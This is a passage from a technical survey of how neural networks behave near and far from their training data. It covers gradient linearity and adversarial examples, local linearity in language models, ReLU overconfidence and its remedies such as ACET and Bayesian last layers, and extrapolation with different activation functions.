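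| Montanari and Wu | One, with a separate theorem for more | Grows with d at any rate | Continuous and non-constant, with slope bounded by a polynomial | Along the gradient only |

The first three results also require the dimensions to grow with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Montanari and Wu's general theorem gives no rate at which the success probability approaches 1, though they derive one for activation functions of bounded slope.

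These conditions describe limits, and real networks can be far from them. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the smallest width to exceed (log w)^(240h), where w is the largest width and h is the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer and a largest width of 1,000, that is more than 10²⁰⁰, before counting the other constants. The experiments of Bubeck and colleagues are better evidence about networks of practical size.

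How far the gradient predicts the output also depends on the size of the input, except in networks such as bias-free ReLU ones, where scaling the input only scales the output. Montanari and Wu give the example of the activation max(0, t − 1). If ‖x‖ is much smaller than √d, every hidden unit receives a value well below 1 and outputs zero, so a small perturbation doesn't change the network's output. The function is linear there and has no adversarial examples nearby.

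### Measurements on trained image classifiers

All these theorems are about networks with random weights, as at the start of training. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Melamed and colleagues proved that they do in certain directions if the network has one hidden layer and the training data lie in a flat subspace. Digit images whose border pixels are always black are an example of such data.

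When the training inputs all lie in an ℓ-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weight vector only by adding multiples of those inputs. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace never changes, so in those directions the trained network still resembles a random one. The gradient's perpendicular component hardly changes over perpendicular steps much shorter than √(d − ℓ). The proof assumes that only the first layer learns, that d − ℓ is a fixed fraction of d, and that the width is at least proportional to d − ℓ. It also requires a smooth activation function whose slope never falls below some positive constant, which excludes ReLU.

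This result applies to a neighbourhood of the input, but only in directions in which the training data do not vary. For example, if a border pixel was black in every training image, brightening it would change the output almost linearly, with a slope that depends on the network's random initial weights. The gradient predicts this change, but the network did not learn it from the training data.

For their measurements, Melamed and colleagues used two classifiers trained to resist attacks. One was a convolutional network, WRN-28-10, for CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The other was Swin-L, a transformer for the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet. From each test image, they moved in 100 equal steps within budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 respectively, either in a random direction or along the gradient. At each point x₀ + v they computed

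α = ‖∇N(x₀ + v) − ∇N(x₀)‖ / ‖∇N(x₀)‖

In random directions, α stayed very small and varied little between images. Along the gradient, each of the hundred steps changed the gradient only slightly, but the changes accumulated and α became noticeably larger. In the paper's examples, the logits on the way to an adversarial example stayed close to the straight lines predicted from the starting image. The logits looked less linear for a photograph that a standard set of attacks had failed to get misclassified.

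The average α was nearly the same for both classifiers, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many values. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a sign of near-linearity even along the gradient, because α should not grow with dimension. The comparison is a weak test of this because the classifiers differ in architecture and training data, and the ImageNet budget was half the size. Mesoscopic linearity is also defined for steps that become negligible relative to √d as d grows, whereas a step that changes every value by ε has length ε√d, a constant fraction of √d.

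It is also unclear how far the measurements apply to ordinary classifiers. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient changed by more than 250% on average (an α above 2.5) in the normally trained networks they examined. Robust training can make a network more linear. Melamed and colleagues acknowledge that the success of multi-step attacks shows standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale.

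### Whether whole networks are almost linear

A stronger claim is that deep networks are almost linear throughout. Its supporters point out that moving in a straight line through the internal space of an image generator can add sunglasses or long hair to a face. Linear classifiers can also detect many concepts in a network's activations, and averaging the weights of two related models often gives a working model.

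Critics propose testing linearity directly by comparing f(kx) with k·f(x), and f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y), on ordinary inputs. They would judge the gaps against the usual difference between the outputs for two unrelated inputs.

The first comparison is too easy for some networks. A ReLU network without offsets satisfies f(kx) = k·f(x) exactly for every positive k, because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z). The random network with 10,000 units therefore has zero error on this comparison, even though its gradient changes by 71% over a distance of ‖x‖. The second comparison is too strict, because an affine function with constant b has an error of b at every input, even though its gradient never changes.

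Comparing f at the midpoint of x and y with the average of f(x) and f(y) avoids both problems and keeps pixel values within their normal range. The two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) fails this version of the test because it gives 0.5 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, but 1 at their midpoint.

Supporters of the claim that neural networks are linear agree that the mapping from input to output is non-linear. Their narrower claim is that a network encodes its input into an internal space where features correspond to directions and can be added together, and then decodes the result. This is useful for controlling a network from within, but it is little help in predicting how the network handles unfamiliar inputs, because a non-linear encoder determines where those inputs fall in that space. The success of averaging models concerns linearity in the weights, which is a separate property.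 Supporters also acknowledge that researchers who search with linear tools may miss anything a network represents non-linearly.

### Language models at a single input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found that for a given text, a linear map can reproduce a language model's output almost exactly. Language models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding. Golden computed one matrix per token, multiplied each embedding by its matrix, and added the results. The sum matched the model's final output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The method worked on Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other open models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

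The method freezes the non-linear factors at the values they take for that text. These factors are the attention weights (which set how much each token draws on the others), the divisors in the normalisation layers, and part of each activation function. The resulting linear map is exact at that input but much less accurate than the gradient nearby. For example, the Swish function is x·sigmoid(x). At x = 2 the sigmoid equals 0.881, and freezing it leaves the linear map 0.881x, which gives the correct value of 1.762. At x = 3 the frozen map gives 2.642, while the first-order prediction from x = 2, using the slope of 1.091, gives 2.852. The true value is 2.858.

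An exact match at one input is also a weak condition, because for any function f and any non-zero x, the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to f(x). Golden's matrices are more informative because they are derived from the model's own computation, and he uses them to study which concepts contribute to a prediction. But he states that the match holds only at the input itself, that the matrices differ greatly a short distance away, and that the mapping is not piecewise linear. In the earlier bias-free ReLU image networks, by contrast, a single matrix can give the exact output throughout a linear region. Despite the paper's title, its result cannot be used to predict what a language model will do with a new text.

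### Language models over a neighbourhood

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, computed Jacobians, the matrices of slopes from a layer's input to its output, at activations that the model reaches on different texts. Jacobians from the same layer were strongly correlated, so the slopes measured on one text help predict the slopes on another.

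There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to whole models. Each layer adds its result to its input, so its Jacobians all contain the identity matrix, which alone makes them somewhat correlated. Small errors can also compound across layers. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and a 5% error in each could in the worst case produce a result 1.05²⁸ ≈ 3.9 times the correct value.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, measured the effect on the final output. They gave GPT-2-style models a list of capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is" and recorded the gap between the logits for "Madrid" and "London". They then added vectors of increasing size to the layer 7 activations at the last token. Over the range they show, the change in the gap mostly differed from the linear prediction by less than 20%. Adding two vectors together had roughly the sum of their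 separate effects, as the additivity test requires, although only around one input. Beyond that range, the errors grew. Some of the gradient's predictions at other layers and tokens were good, and others were very wrong.

Activation patching provides data on whether the gradient predicts how the output differs between two real texts, which changes chosen by size do not show. Researchers run a model on one text, replace an internal activation with the one from another text, and measure the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates the same change from the gradient, so the difference between the estimate and the measured change is the linearisation error over a distance that real inputs produce.

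That error can be severe. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 Large on sentences where the model must work out who receives something. For the outputs of its feedforward layers, the correlation between gradient-based estimates and true effects was 0.006. Replacing the gradients with coefficients from another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, raised it to 0.956. An estimate linear in the activation change can therefore track the effects of even these large changes, but the local gradient gives the wrong coefficients.

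Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector by its own spread, was one suspected cause of the error in gradient estimates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing it from GPT-2 Small did not make the estimates more accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to a quadratic term, with a smaller cubic remainder. When the quadratic term dominates, halving the change in the activations halves the first-order estimate and quarters the error, so the relative error halves. This fits the finding that small changes are predictable. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in an experiment on GPT-2.

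The accuracy of gradient estimates also varies between models built for similar work. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The estimates had a correlation with the true effects of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

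## ReLU classifiers grow certain far from their training data

The gradient at an input usually predicts a network's output less accurately farther from that input. But far enough from the origin along any ray, a ReLU network becomes exactly affine again. Hein and colleagues proved that this makes a ReLU classifier's confidence approach 100% along almost every ray, whether or not the inputs there resemble any class.

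### From one linear region to full confidence

Scaling an input x by a growing factor t moves the point tx outwards along a ray from the origin. Because the linear regions are convex and finite in number, tx eventually stays in one unbounded region, where the network applies a single affine map with matrix V and offset a.

Let vₖ be the row of V for class k and aₖ the offset for that class. The logit of class k at tx is

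t(vₖ·x) + aₖ

Let c be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over another class j is

t(v_c − vⱼ)·x + (a_c − aⱼ)

The first term grows in proportion to t and the second stays fixed. Class c therefore overtakes every other class eventually, even if it starts behind, and its lead keeps growing. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(logit of c) gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−lead over j))

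where the sum runs over all the other classes. Each exponential tends to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose two classes have equal offsets and one's lead over the other grows by 0.2 per unit of distance. The confidence is 0.88 at distance 10, where the lead is 2, and 0.99995 at distance 50, where the lead is 10. Each further 11.5 units divides the other class's probability by about ten.

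Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides every logit by a constant, does not help. With a constant of 5, the lead would grow by 0.04 per unit, and the classifier would still reach a confidence of 0.99995 at distance 250. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the classifier assigns high confidence to inputs far from the training data.

The proof uses only the finished network, so it applies no matter how the weights were found. Rocha and colleagues warn against confusing results like this one, which follow from the architecture, with results about the functions that gradient descent converges to.

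### When the condition on the affine map fails

The theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If the rows differ, two classes can tie for the fastest-growing logit only when (v_c − vⱼ)·x = 0. The inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with no volume, so the theorem covers "almost" every ray. If the two leading classes have identical rows, the gap between their logits stays at a_c − aⱼ however far the input moves along the ray. If their offsets are also equal, each of the two probabilities approaches 50%.

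Hein and colleagues regard the condition as very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the output is constant. But regions with constant output can exist. If the first layer has fewer units than the input has coordinates, and its weight vectors are linearly independent, some direction makes every unit's weighted sum negative. Far out in that direction, the layer outputs zero, V is the zero matrix and the confidence stops changing. Such directions are rare in a wide layer. With 100 units and random weights, a random direction has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of switching them all off. A violation affects only the rays that end in that region.

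### Why an RBF classifier becomes unsure

Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for a classifier made of RBF units centred on the training points xₗ. Its logits are

fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ·exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where γ sets how quickly each unit's response fades. If x is at least a distance r from every training point, no class can lead another by more than A·exp(−γr²). Here A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights, found by adding up |wₖₗ − wⱼₗ| over the training points. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once

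r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(A / log(1 + Kε))

For two classes with A = 10 and γ = 0.1, both probabilities lie between 49% and 51% at distances of 7.9 or more. Doubling the weights raises this threshold only to 8.3, because A appears inside a logarithm.

A ReLU network multiplies the input by weights, so larger inputs can produce larger logits. The RBF formula uses the input only to compute distances, and its exponential shrinks as those distances grow, so all the logits approach zero and the class probabilities approach equality. Bounding the logits would not be enough to ensure this, because logits that levelled off at different values would still give unequal probabilities. The 2014 RBF network also relied on this decay to reject noise.

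### What happens within the pixel range

The theorem does not guarantee high confidence on valid images, because their pixel values are limited, but Hein and colleagues used its construction to look for confident mistakes. They scaled up images of uniform random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

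Most of the enlarged images had pixels outside the valid range. With those pixels clipped to the limit, the normally trained networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 leaves only about 12% of its values below the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 inputs are nearly white.

The networks were less confident on noise that had not been scaled up. On the blurred noise images described earlier, average confidence was 46% for the MNIST network, 61% for CIFAR-100, 72% for SVHN and 83% for CIFAR-10. Each figure is lower than the network's confidence on its own test images, consistent with other evidence that confidence falls on shifted inputs. But each is far higher than if the network had given every class equal probability, which would be 1% for CIFAR-100 and 10% for the others.

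This is a problem when a confidence threshold fails to separate noise from real images. For MNIST, a threshold that accepted 95% of the test digits rejected all the noise. For CIFAR-10, a threshold set the same way accepted 82% of the noise. The separation also disappeared when a PGD attack changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence. Average confidence on these images reached about 100% for all four networks, though the images still looked like noise.

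### Training on worst-case noise

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), the method that Hein and colleagues proposed, lowers confidence on noise and in the neighbourhood of each noise image. It minimises

average cross-entropy on the training data + λ·average over noise images Z of [max log confidence at u]

The maximum is over all images u that differ from Z by at most 0.3 per pixel. Finding it exactly is impractical, so the researchers approximated it with 40 steps of PGD. They set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise images. A simpler version, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), trains on the noise images without searching for the maximum.

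The table gives each network's average confidence. "Worst-case noise" is noise altered by 200 steps of PGD, a stronger attack than the one used in training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | Letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
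| MNIST | Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

CEDA taught the CIFAR-10 network to reject noise, but small changes to the noise made it confident again. ACET removed most of this weakness. Neither method helped with unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, such as CIFAR-100 photographs, so learning to reject unstructured images evidently does not teach a network to recognise that an object is unfamiliar.

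ACET had little effect on accuracy. The error rate rose from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST and from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100, and it fell slightly on the other two datasets. The main drawback is that the search makes training about as computationally complex as ordinary adversarial training. ACET also unexpectedly lowered confidence on adversarial examples made from real test images, although it does not train on such examples. For SVHN, average confidence on these examples fell from 100% to 36.9%.

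A network trained with ACET is still a ReLU network, so its confidence still approaches 100% far from the training data. For it to reach 99.9% confidence on noise, the noise had to be scaled up by a median factor of 45.3 for CIFAR-10, up from 8.1, and 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST. For CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. After the pixels were moved back into range, the ACET network was more than 95% confident on at most 3.4% of images for three datasets, but on 50.2% for SVHN.

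### Averaging over uncertain weights

Preventing the effect at every distance requires changing the model, and one option is to treat its weights as uncertain. Ordinary training picks a single value for each weight, although other values might fit the data about as well. A Bayesian treatment gives the weights a probability distribution and averages the predictions over it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analysed normally distributed weights in a two-class classifier.

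Suppose that, across the possible weights, the gap between the two logits has mean m and standard deviation s. The averaged probability of the first class is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = m / √(1 + πs²/8)

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance. So does s, because an uncertain slope causes an error that grows with distance. Their ratio z therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence levels off below 100%.

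In the earlier example, the gap grows by 0.2 per unit of distance. If that slope has a standard deviation of 0.2, the confidence is 78% at distance 10 and 83% at distance 50, and it approaches a limit of 83.1%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the limit is 96%. The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but that limit can still be high.

Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough for the guarantee. If those weights have mean vector μ, and the variance in their most certain direction is λ_min, the far-away value of |z| is at most

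‖μ‖ / √(πλ_min/8)

Kristiadi and colleagues mainly used a Laplace approximation, which requires no retraining. It centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the training objective. The formula for z leaves the predicted class unchanged, because z always has the same sign as m. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the original network, 1.7 seconds when only the last layer's weights were treated as uncertain, and 100 seconds or more when every layer's were.

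A network trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on noise images multiplied by 100. Treating the last layer's weights as uncertain lowered this to 50.6%, almost exactly the 50% of a uniform prediction. It also lowered confidence on real test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The theorem covers only two classes, and the results with ten classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the MNIST network's only from 100% to 99.9%. An approximation covering all layers lowered the MNIST network's confidence to 55.6%.

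Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLU units, which makes the variance s² grow only with the square of distance, so s grows no faster than m. They added a random function made of infinitely many ReLU units whose breakpoints lie at ever greater distances. More of these units switch on as the input moves away, so the variance grows with the cube of distance. As a result, z falls towards zero and the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K.

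The added function has a mean of zero and almost no variance near the data, so users can attach it to an existing Bayesian network without retraining. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.2, adding a variance of 0.001r³ at distance r gives a confidence of 74% at distance 50 and 54% at 5,000. The proof relies on the approximate formula for z and treats the network as linear in its weights.

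The extension helped reject ordinary unfamiliar images far more for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. With a threshold that accepted 95% of real test images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning the extension on noise images reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2% but made confidence on familiar images slightly less accurate.

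### Comparing an input with the training data

A classifier can also estimate directly whether an input belongs to the training distribution. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a ReLU classifier with two density estimates, one for the training data and one for a broad collection of other images. If b is the ratio of the first density to the second, and both sources are equally likely beforehand, the probability of class k is

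(b·pₖ + 1/K) / (b + 1)

where pₖ is the ReLU classifier's own probability. When b is large the classifier decides, and when b is near zero every class gets 1/K.

Both densities are sums of normal distributions, and the distributions for the other images are wider. The density for the training data therefore falls faster with distance, so b approaches zero. For example, suppose the densities are one-dimensional normal distributions with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 for the training data and 2 for the other images. With ten classes, the combined confidence is then 38% at distance 2 from the centre and 10.02% at distance 5, even if the ReLU classifier is 100% certain.

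The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K. Meinke and Hein also derived an upper limit on the confidence over a whole ball of inputs. They used PGD to search balls around noise images where their model's confidence was provably below 1.1/K. Each of the other detection methods failed on inputs found this way for at least one dataset.

*PRESCRIBE* (2025) applies a related idea to predicting how single cells respond to interventions. It restates an earlier theorem about a density estimate over a ReLU network's features. As inputs move far from the training data, the features grow without limit, so the estimated density and the evidence for the prediction go to zero. The theorem requires the density to have bounded derivatives and the rows of each linear region's matrix to be linearly independent, which is a stronger condition than having no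 two rows alike.

However, simple densities describe complex images poorly, so they give no useful guarantee for unfamiliar images close to the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) addresses this case with a training method that computes an upper bound on the confidence around each unfamiliar image and minimises that bound. A better attack could exceed the maximum that PGD finds for ACET, but no attack within the same limit can exceed the computed bound. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein note in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021) that the bounds are tight enough only for fairly shallow networks, which limited accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 91%.

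They avoided this limit by training a separate network to estimate q, the probability that an input belongs to the training distribution. The final probability of class k is q·pₖ + (1 − q)/K, where pₖ is the main classifier's probability for that class and K is the number of classes. If the computed upper bound on q around an unfamiliar image is 5%, the final confidence with ten classes cannot exceed 0.05 + 0.95/10 = 14.5%. The main classifier can have any architecture, because the bound on q doesn't depend on it.

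The separate network also prevents certainty far from the training data. Its last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU units feeding it never output less than zero, so the score for q can only fall when those units grow along a ray. The ReLU network's linear growth then drives q to zero and the confidence to 1/K.

### Predicting far ahead in time

Some inputs, such as time, have no upper limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, use a brain scan, its date and the patient's earlier records to predict which of three disease stages the patient has reached. Only the date moves far from the training data, so they extended the theorem to cases where only part of the input grows.

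The fixed inputs contribute a constant to each first-layer unit. Adding that constant to the unit's offset leaves a smaller ReLU network whose inputs all grow. The original proof applies to this network, provided the rows of V differ in the columns for the growing inputs. A network that ignored the date could meet the original condition, but its confidence would be the same for every year.

Hoffmann and Klein's model uses each patient's records to produce last-layer weights for that patient. The Bayesian version treats these weights as uncertain, which adds one to two seconds per patient. It is guaranteed to be less overconfident about distant dates than the same model with fixed weights.

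They trained the model on 942 observations from 2005 to 2008 and report substantially better long-term predictions from the Bayesian version. The evidence is limited because the long-term test data include only 92 observations from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 to 2025.

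## Fitting a curve and leaving the training range, with different activation functions

In a classifier, softmax turns the straight-line growth of the logits into near-certainty. A regression network predicts a number directly, so its predictions follow the straight line and are right only if the true function also continues in a straight line. Predictions beyond the training range depend on the activation function, the training data and which of many possible fits training produces.

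### How quickly a ReLU network becomes linear

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so it is eventually affine along every ray, but this says nothing about how far away that happens. A network trained on inputs between −1 and 1 could contain the unit ReLU(x − 1,000,000), which changes the slope only at a million. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a rate for networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error. At distance t from the origin in direction v, the slope along the ray satisfies

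|(f(tv + hv) − f(tv))/h − β| ≤ C/t

where h is the length of a further step outwards. The limiting slope β and the constant C depend on the training data and the direction.

The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Each weight then hardly moves, and the network stays linear in its weights throughout training. Its predictions match those of kernel regression, which multiplies the similarity between a new input and each training input by a fitted coefficient, then adds up the results. This similarity, or kernel, compares the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at the two inputs. Equivalently, each random hidden unit supplies fixed features, and training finds the smallest coefficients on them that fit the data exactly.

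The rate 1/t comes from the units' offsets. A hidden unit with weights w and offset b is on at x = tv if w·v + b/t is positive, so the offset matters less as t grows. If the weights and offsets come from the same normal distribution, the share of units that switch on or off beyond distance t is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. Counting regions would not help here because an infinitely wide network has infinitely many breakpoints.

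Since C is unknown, the theorem alone cannot show that the straight line begins near the data. Xu and colleagues checked this on ordinary networks with two or four layers, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network, they chose 5,000 random directions, recorded the predictions from the edge of the training range to ten times that range beyond it, and fitted a straight line. In the main text, they report that R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they report this for only a little more than 96% of the results. An exact parabola over the same stretch would score about 0.95, so a score above 0.99 distinguishes a line from a parabola, though by a small margin.

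### Which functions a ReLU network can continue

The target does not have to be linear overall, because its slope can differ from one ray to another. The L1 norm, |x₁| + |x₂| + …, has corners, but it is linear along every ray from the origin because multiplying the input by t multiplies the norm by t. Along a ray, a quadratic form grows as t², a sum of square roots grows as √t, and a cosine oscillates.

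Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on inputs within 0.5 or 1 of the origin and tested them on ranges extending to 2, 5 or 10. The networks extrapolated linear functions well under many training settings, but extrapolated the L1 norm well only under suitable ones. They failed on the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. The square root flattens out as x grows, but its slope at x = 1 is still 0.5, and following that slope to x = 10 gives 5.5 instead of 3.2.

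### Training data in every direction

A ReLU network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear. Suppose the target is 2x and all the training inputs are positive. The function 2·ReLU(x) fits them perfectly, but at x = −5 it gives 0 instead of −10. For a network without offsets, training in the NTK regime produces exactly this function, because no training input activates the units that respond to negative inputs, so their coefficients stay at zero.

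Linear regression through the origin needs one example to find the slope, or d linearly independent examples if there are d inputs. For a ReLU network in the NTK regime, Xu and colleagues proved that 2d examples are enough if they lie along d perpendicular directions and their opposites. They computed the kernel solution for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision. They also proved that if the examples are drawn at random from a distribution that covers a connected set meeting every ray from the origin, the network's predictions converge to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows.

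Experiments with ordinary networks were consistent with the theorem. The researchers used training ranges of ±5 or ±10 and test ranges of up to ±50. Errors were small when the training data surrounded the origin, but much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 in training or when some inputs were always positive or always negative. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations cause a similar problem. If camels appear only in deserts, the training images lack some combinations of features, and a network may extrapolate wrongly to a camel elsewhere. The comparison is an analogy, since the theorem covers only linear targets.

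Whether the condition holds also depends on where the origin is. Inputs between 5 and 10 all lie on one side of zero, but subtracting 7.5 from each puts them on both sides.

### Curvature near the origin

Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, reversed the usual arrangement by keeping the test input near the origin and moving the entire training set infinitely far away in one direction. Under the same NTK assumptions, Kim's theorem states that the prediction near the origin becomes quadratic instead of linear.

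The positions of the breakpoints help explain this. Along any line through the origin, half the breakpoints of the random units described above lie within a distance of 1, and only about 6% lie beyond 10. The slope therefore keeps changing near the origin but hardly changes far away.

A single distant training point is enough to show the shape. Let s be the distance from the origin along the line through that point, with positive s on the opposite side from it. The kernel formula then gives a prediction proportional to

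1 − πs + 2s·arctan(s)

Near the origin this is approximately the parabola 1 − πs + 2s². Far out in either direction the curve approaches a straight line, as the theorem of Xu and colleagues requires. The next term in the expansion is −(2/3)s⁴, so the curve is only approximately quadratic, whereas in Kim's theorem every derivative above the second vanishes. At s = 0.1 the difference is negligible, but at s = 1 the last term of the formula is 1.57, while the parabola's 2s² is 2.

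The curve in this example has the same shape whatever the target function is, so its curvature does not show that the network has learned a curved target. The setup is also unusual, because people commonly centre inputs on zero before training. Kim supports the result with a proof about infinitely wide networks, which does not establish how visible the effect is in networks of ordinary size.

### Three activation functions on x²

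Rocha and colleagues compared ReLU, sigmoid and GELU networks on the target x². Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units and was trained on inputs from −3 to 3. All three fitted the parabola almost exactly within that range but departed from it in different ways outside it.

The ReLU network keeps the slope it had at the edge of the training range. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so the prediction is roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The error of this line is (x − 3)², so the line stays within 1% of the true value until x = 3.33 and within 10% until x = 4.39.

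Each sigmoid unit levels off for large positive and large negative inputs, so the whole network does too. The trained network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both plateaus are well above 9, the value of x² at the edge of the training range, because many units are still changing at that edge. The plateaus differ because different units contribute to each.

The GELU network grew on both sides, with a slope of +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left.

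| Activation | Beyond the training range | Output at x = 200 | Shortfall from 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Straight line, roughly 6x − 9 | About 1,190, from the formula | 97% |
| Sigmoid | Constant on each side | About 20 or 23 | 99.9% |
| GELU | Almost a straight line | About 1,100 | 97% |

The sigmoid network's output is bounded, so its error on x² keeps growing and ends up the largest of the three. Up to x = 6, the GELU network was the closest to the parabola. Rocha and colleagues describe the sigmoid network's error as bounded and consider the unbounded growth of ReLU and GELU a worse kind of failure, but the error is bounded only if the target is too. Levelling off is safer when the target also levels off.

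More training data within the same range does not change these tails. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with a ReLU network of twelve hidden units and increased the number of evenly spaced training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in use only rose from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly moved the breakpoints to better places, and the network was still a straight line past the last one.

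### Why a single GELU unit is misleading

A GELU unit computes x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A single unit keeps rising on only one side, which might suggest that a GELU network also grows on one side and flattens on the other.

But a unit with a negative input weight is a mirror image of one with a positive weight. Adding two opposite units gives

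x·Φ(x) + (−x)·Φ(−x) = x·erf(x/√2)

The units GELU(x) and GELU(−x) add up to x·erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. Near the origin the sum is about 0.8x², which is useful for fitting a parabola. Far from the origin it approaches |x|. At both x = 3 and x = −3 the sum is 2.99, and one of the two units is close to zero.

A trained network combines many such units. In the network with 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's slope far to the right is the sum of input weight times output weight over the units with positive input weights, and its slope far to the left is the same sum over the units with negative input weights. Fitting a symmetric target such as x² generally takes both kinds of unit.

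Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks with widths from 4 to 128. Fourteen had both positive and negative input weights, and their outputs grew on both sides of the training range. The other network had only positive input weights, so its output settled to a constant on the left. It also fit the training data comparatively poorly.

### Units that resemble the target

Other activation functions can do better if their shape suits the target. Xu and colleagues tested units that compute the tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1), cosine or square of their input. Tanh networks extrapolated well only on tanh targets, and only when the training range was wide enough. Cosine networks were hard to train with many inputs, so the researchers used only one or two inputs and reported only the networks that reached a set accuracy on the training data. The cosine results therefore show how successful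 fits extrapolate, but not how often training succeeds.

Two-layer networks with squaring units, trained on quadratic functions between −1 and 1, extrapolated well to the range from −5 to 5, but four-layer networks did not. One layer of squaring units produces polynomials of degree 2 at most, while the three hidden layers of a four-layer network can produce polynomials of degree 8. A stray term of 0.001x⁸ changes the output by at most 0.001 inside the training range, but by about 391 at x = 5, where x² is 25.

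### Periodic activation functions

Neural networks with common activation functions cannot follow a repeating function, such as a sine wave, indefinitely. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that along any ray, a ReLU network of fixed size approaches a straight line and a tanh network approaches a constant. They note that the same argument works for any continuous activation that resembles ReLU or tanh at large inputs, such as Leaky ReLU and Swish.

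Using sin(x) as the activation makes training difficult. Shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, so the loss has infinitely many local minima. Ziyin and colleagues proposed an alternative called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + (1/a)·sin²(ax)

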